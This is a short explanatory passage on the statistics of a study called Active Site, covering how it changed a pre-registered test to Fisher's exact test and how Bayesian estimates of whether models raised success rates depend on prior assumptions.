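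Registering the analysis plan in advance (pre-registration) limits the number of comparisons, but the plan may turn out to be unsuitable. Active Site registered a test based on the normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few successes. Before learning who was in which group, it switched to Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts. A documented change like this keeps most of the benefit of pre-registration. Researchers can also explore the data afterwards if they label those analyses exploratory.

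### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with assumptions about which effects are plausible, and gives the probability that an effect exceeds any chosen size. A safety team may find that more useful than a result of "not significant". But the probability depends on the assumptions, especially when there are few successes.

Active Site's main result shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. Four of 77 participants succeeded with models and five of 76 without them. If every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, these figures alone give about a 37% probability that models help. Active Site's analysis, which also uses the other tasks, puts the probability at 77.8%.

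Active Site chose among four statistical models by checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. The models broadly agreed on the average effect but differed on individual tasks. Researchers should therefore report how their estimates change under other reasonable assumptions, and give the raw counts so that readers can see how much of the estimate comes from the main outcome.
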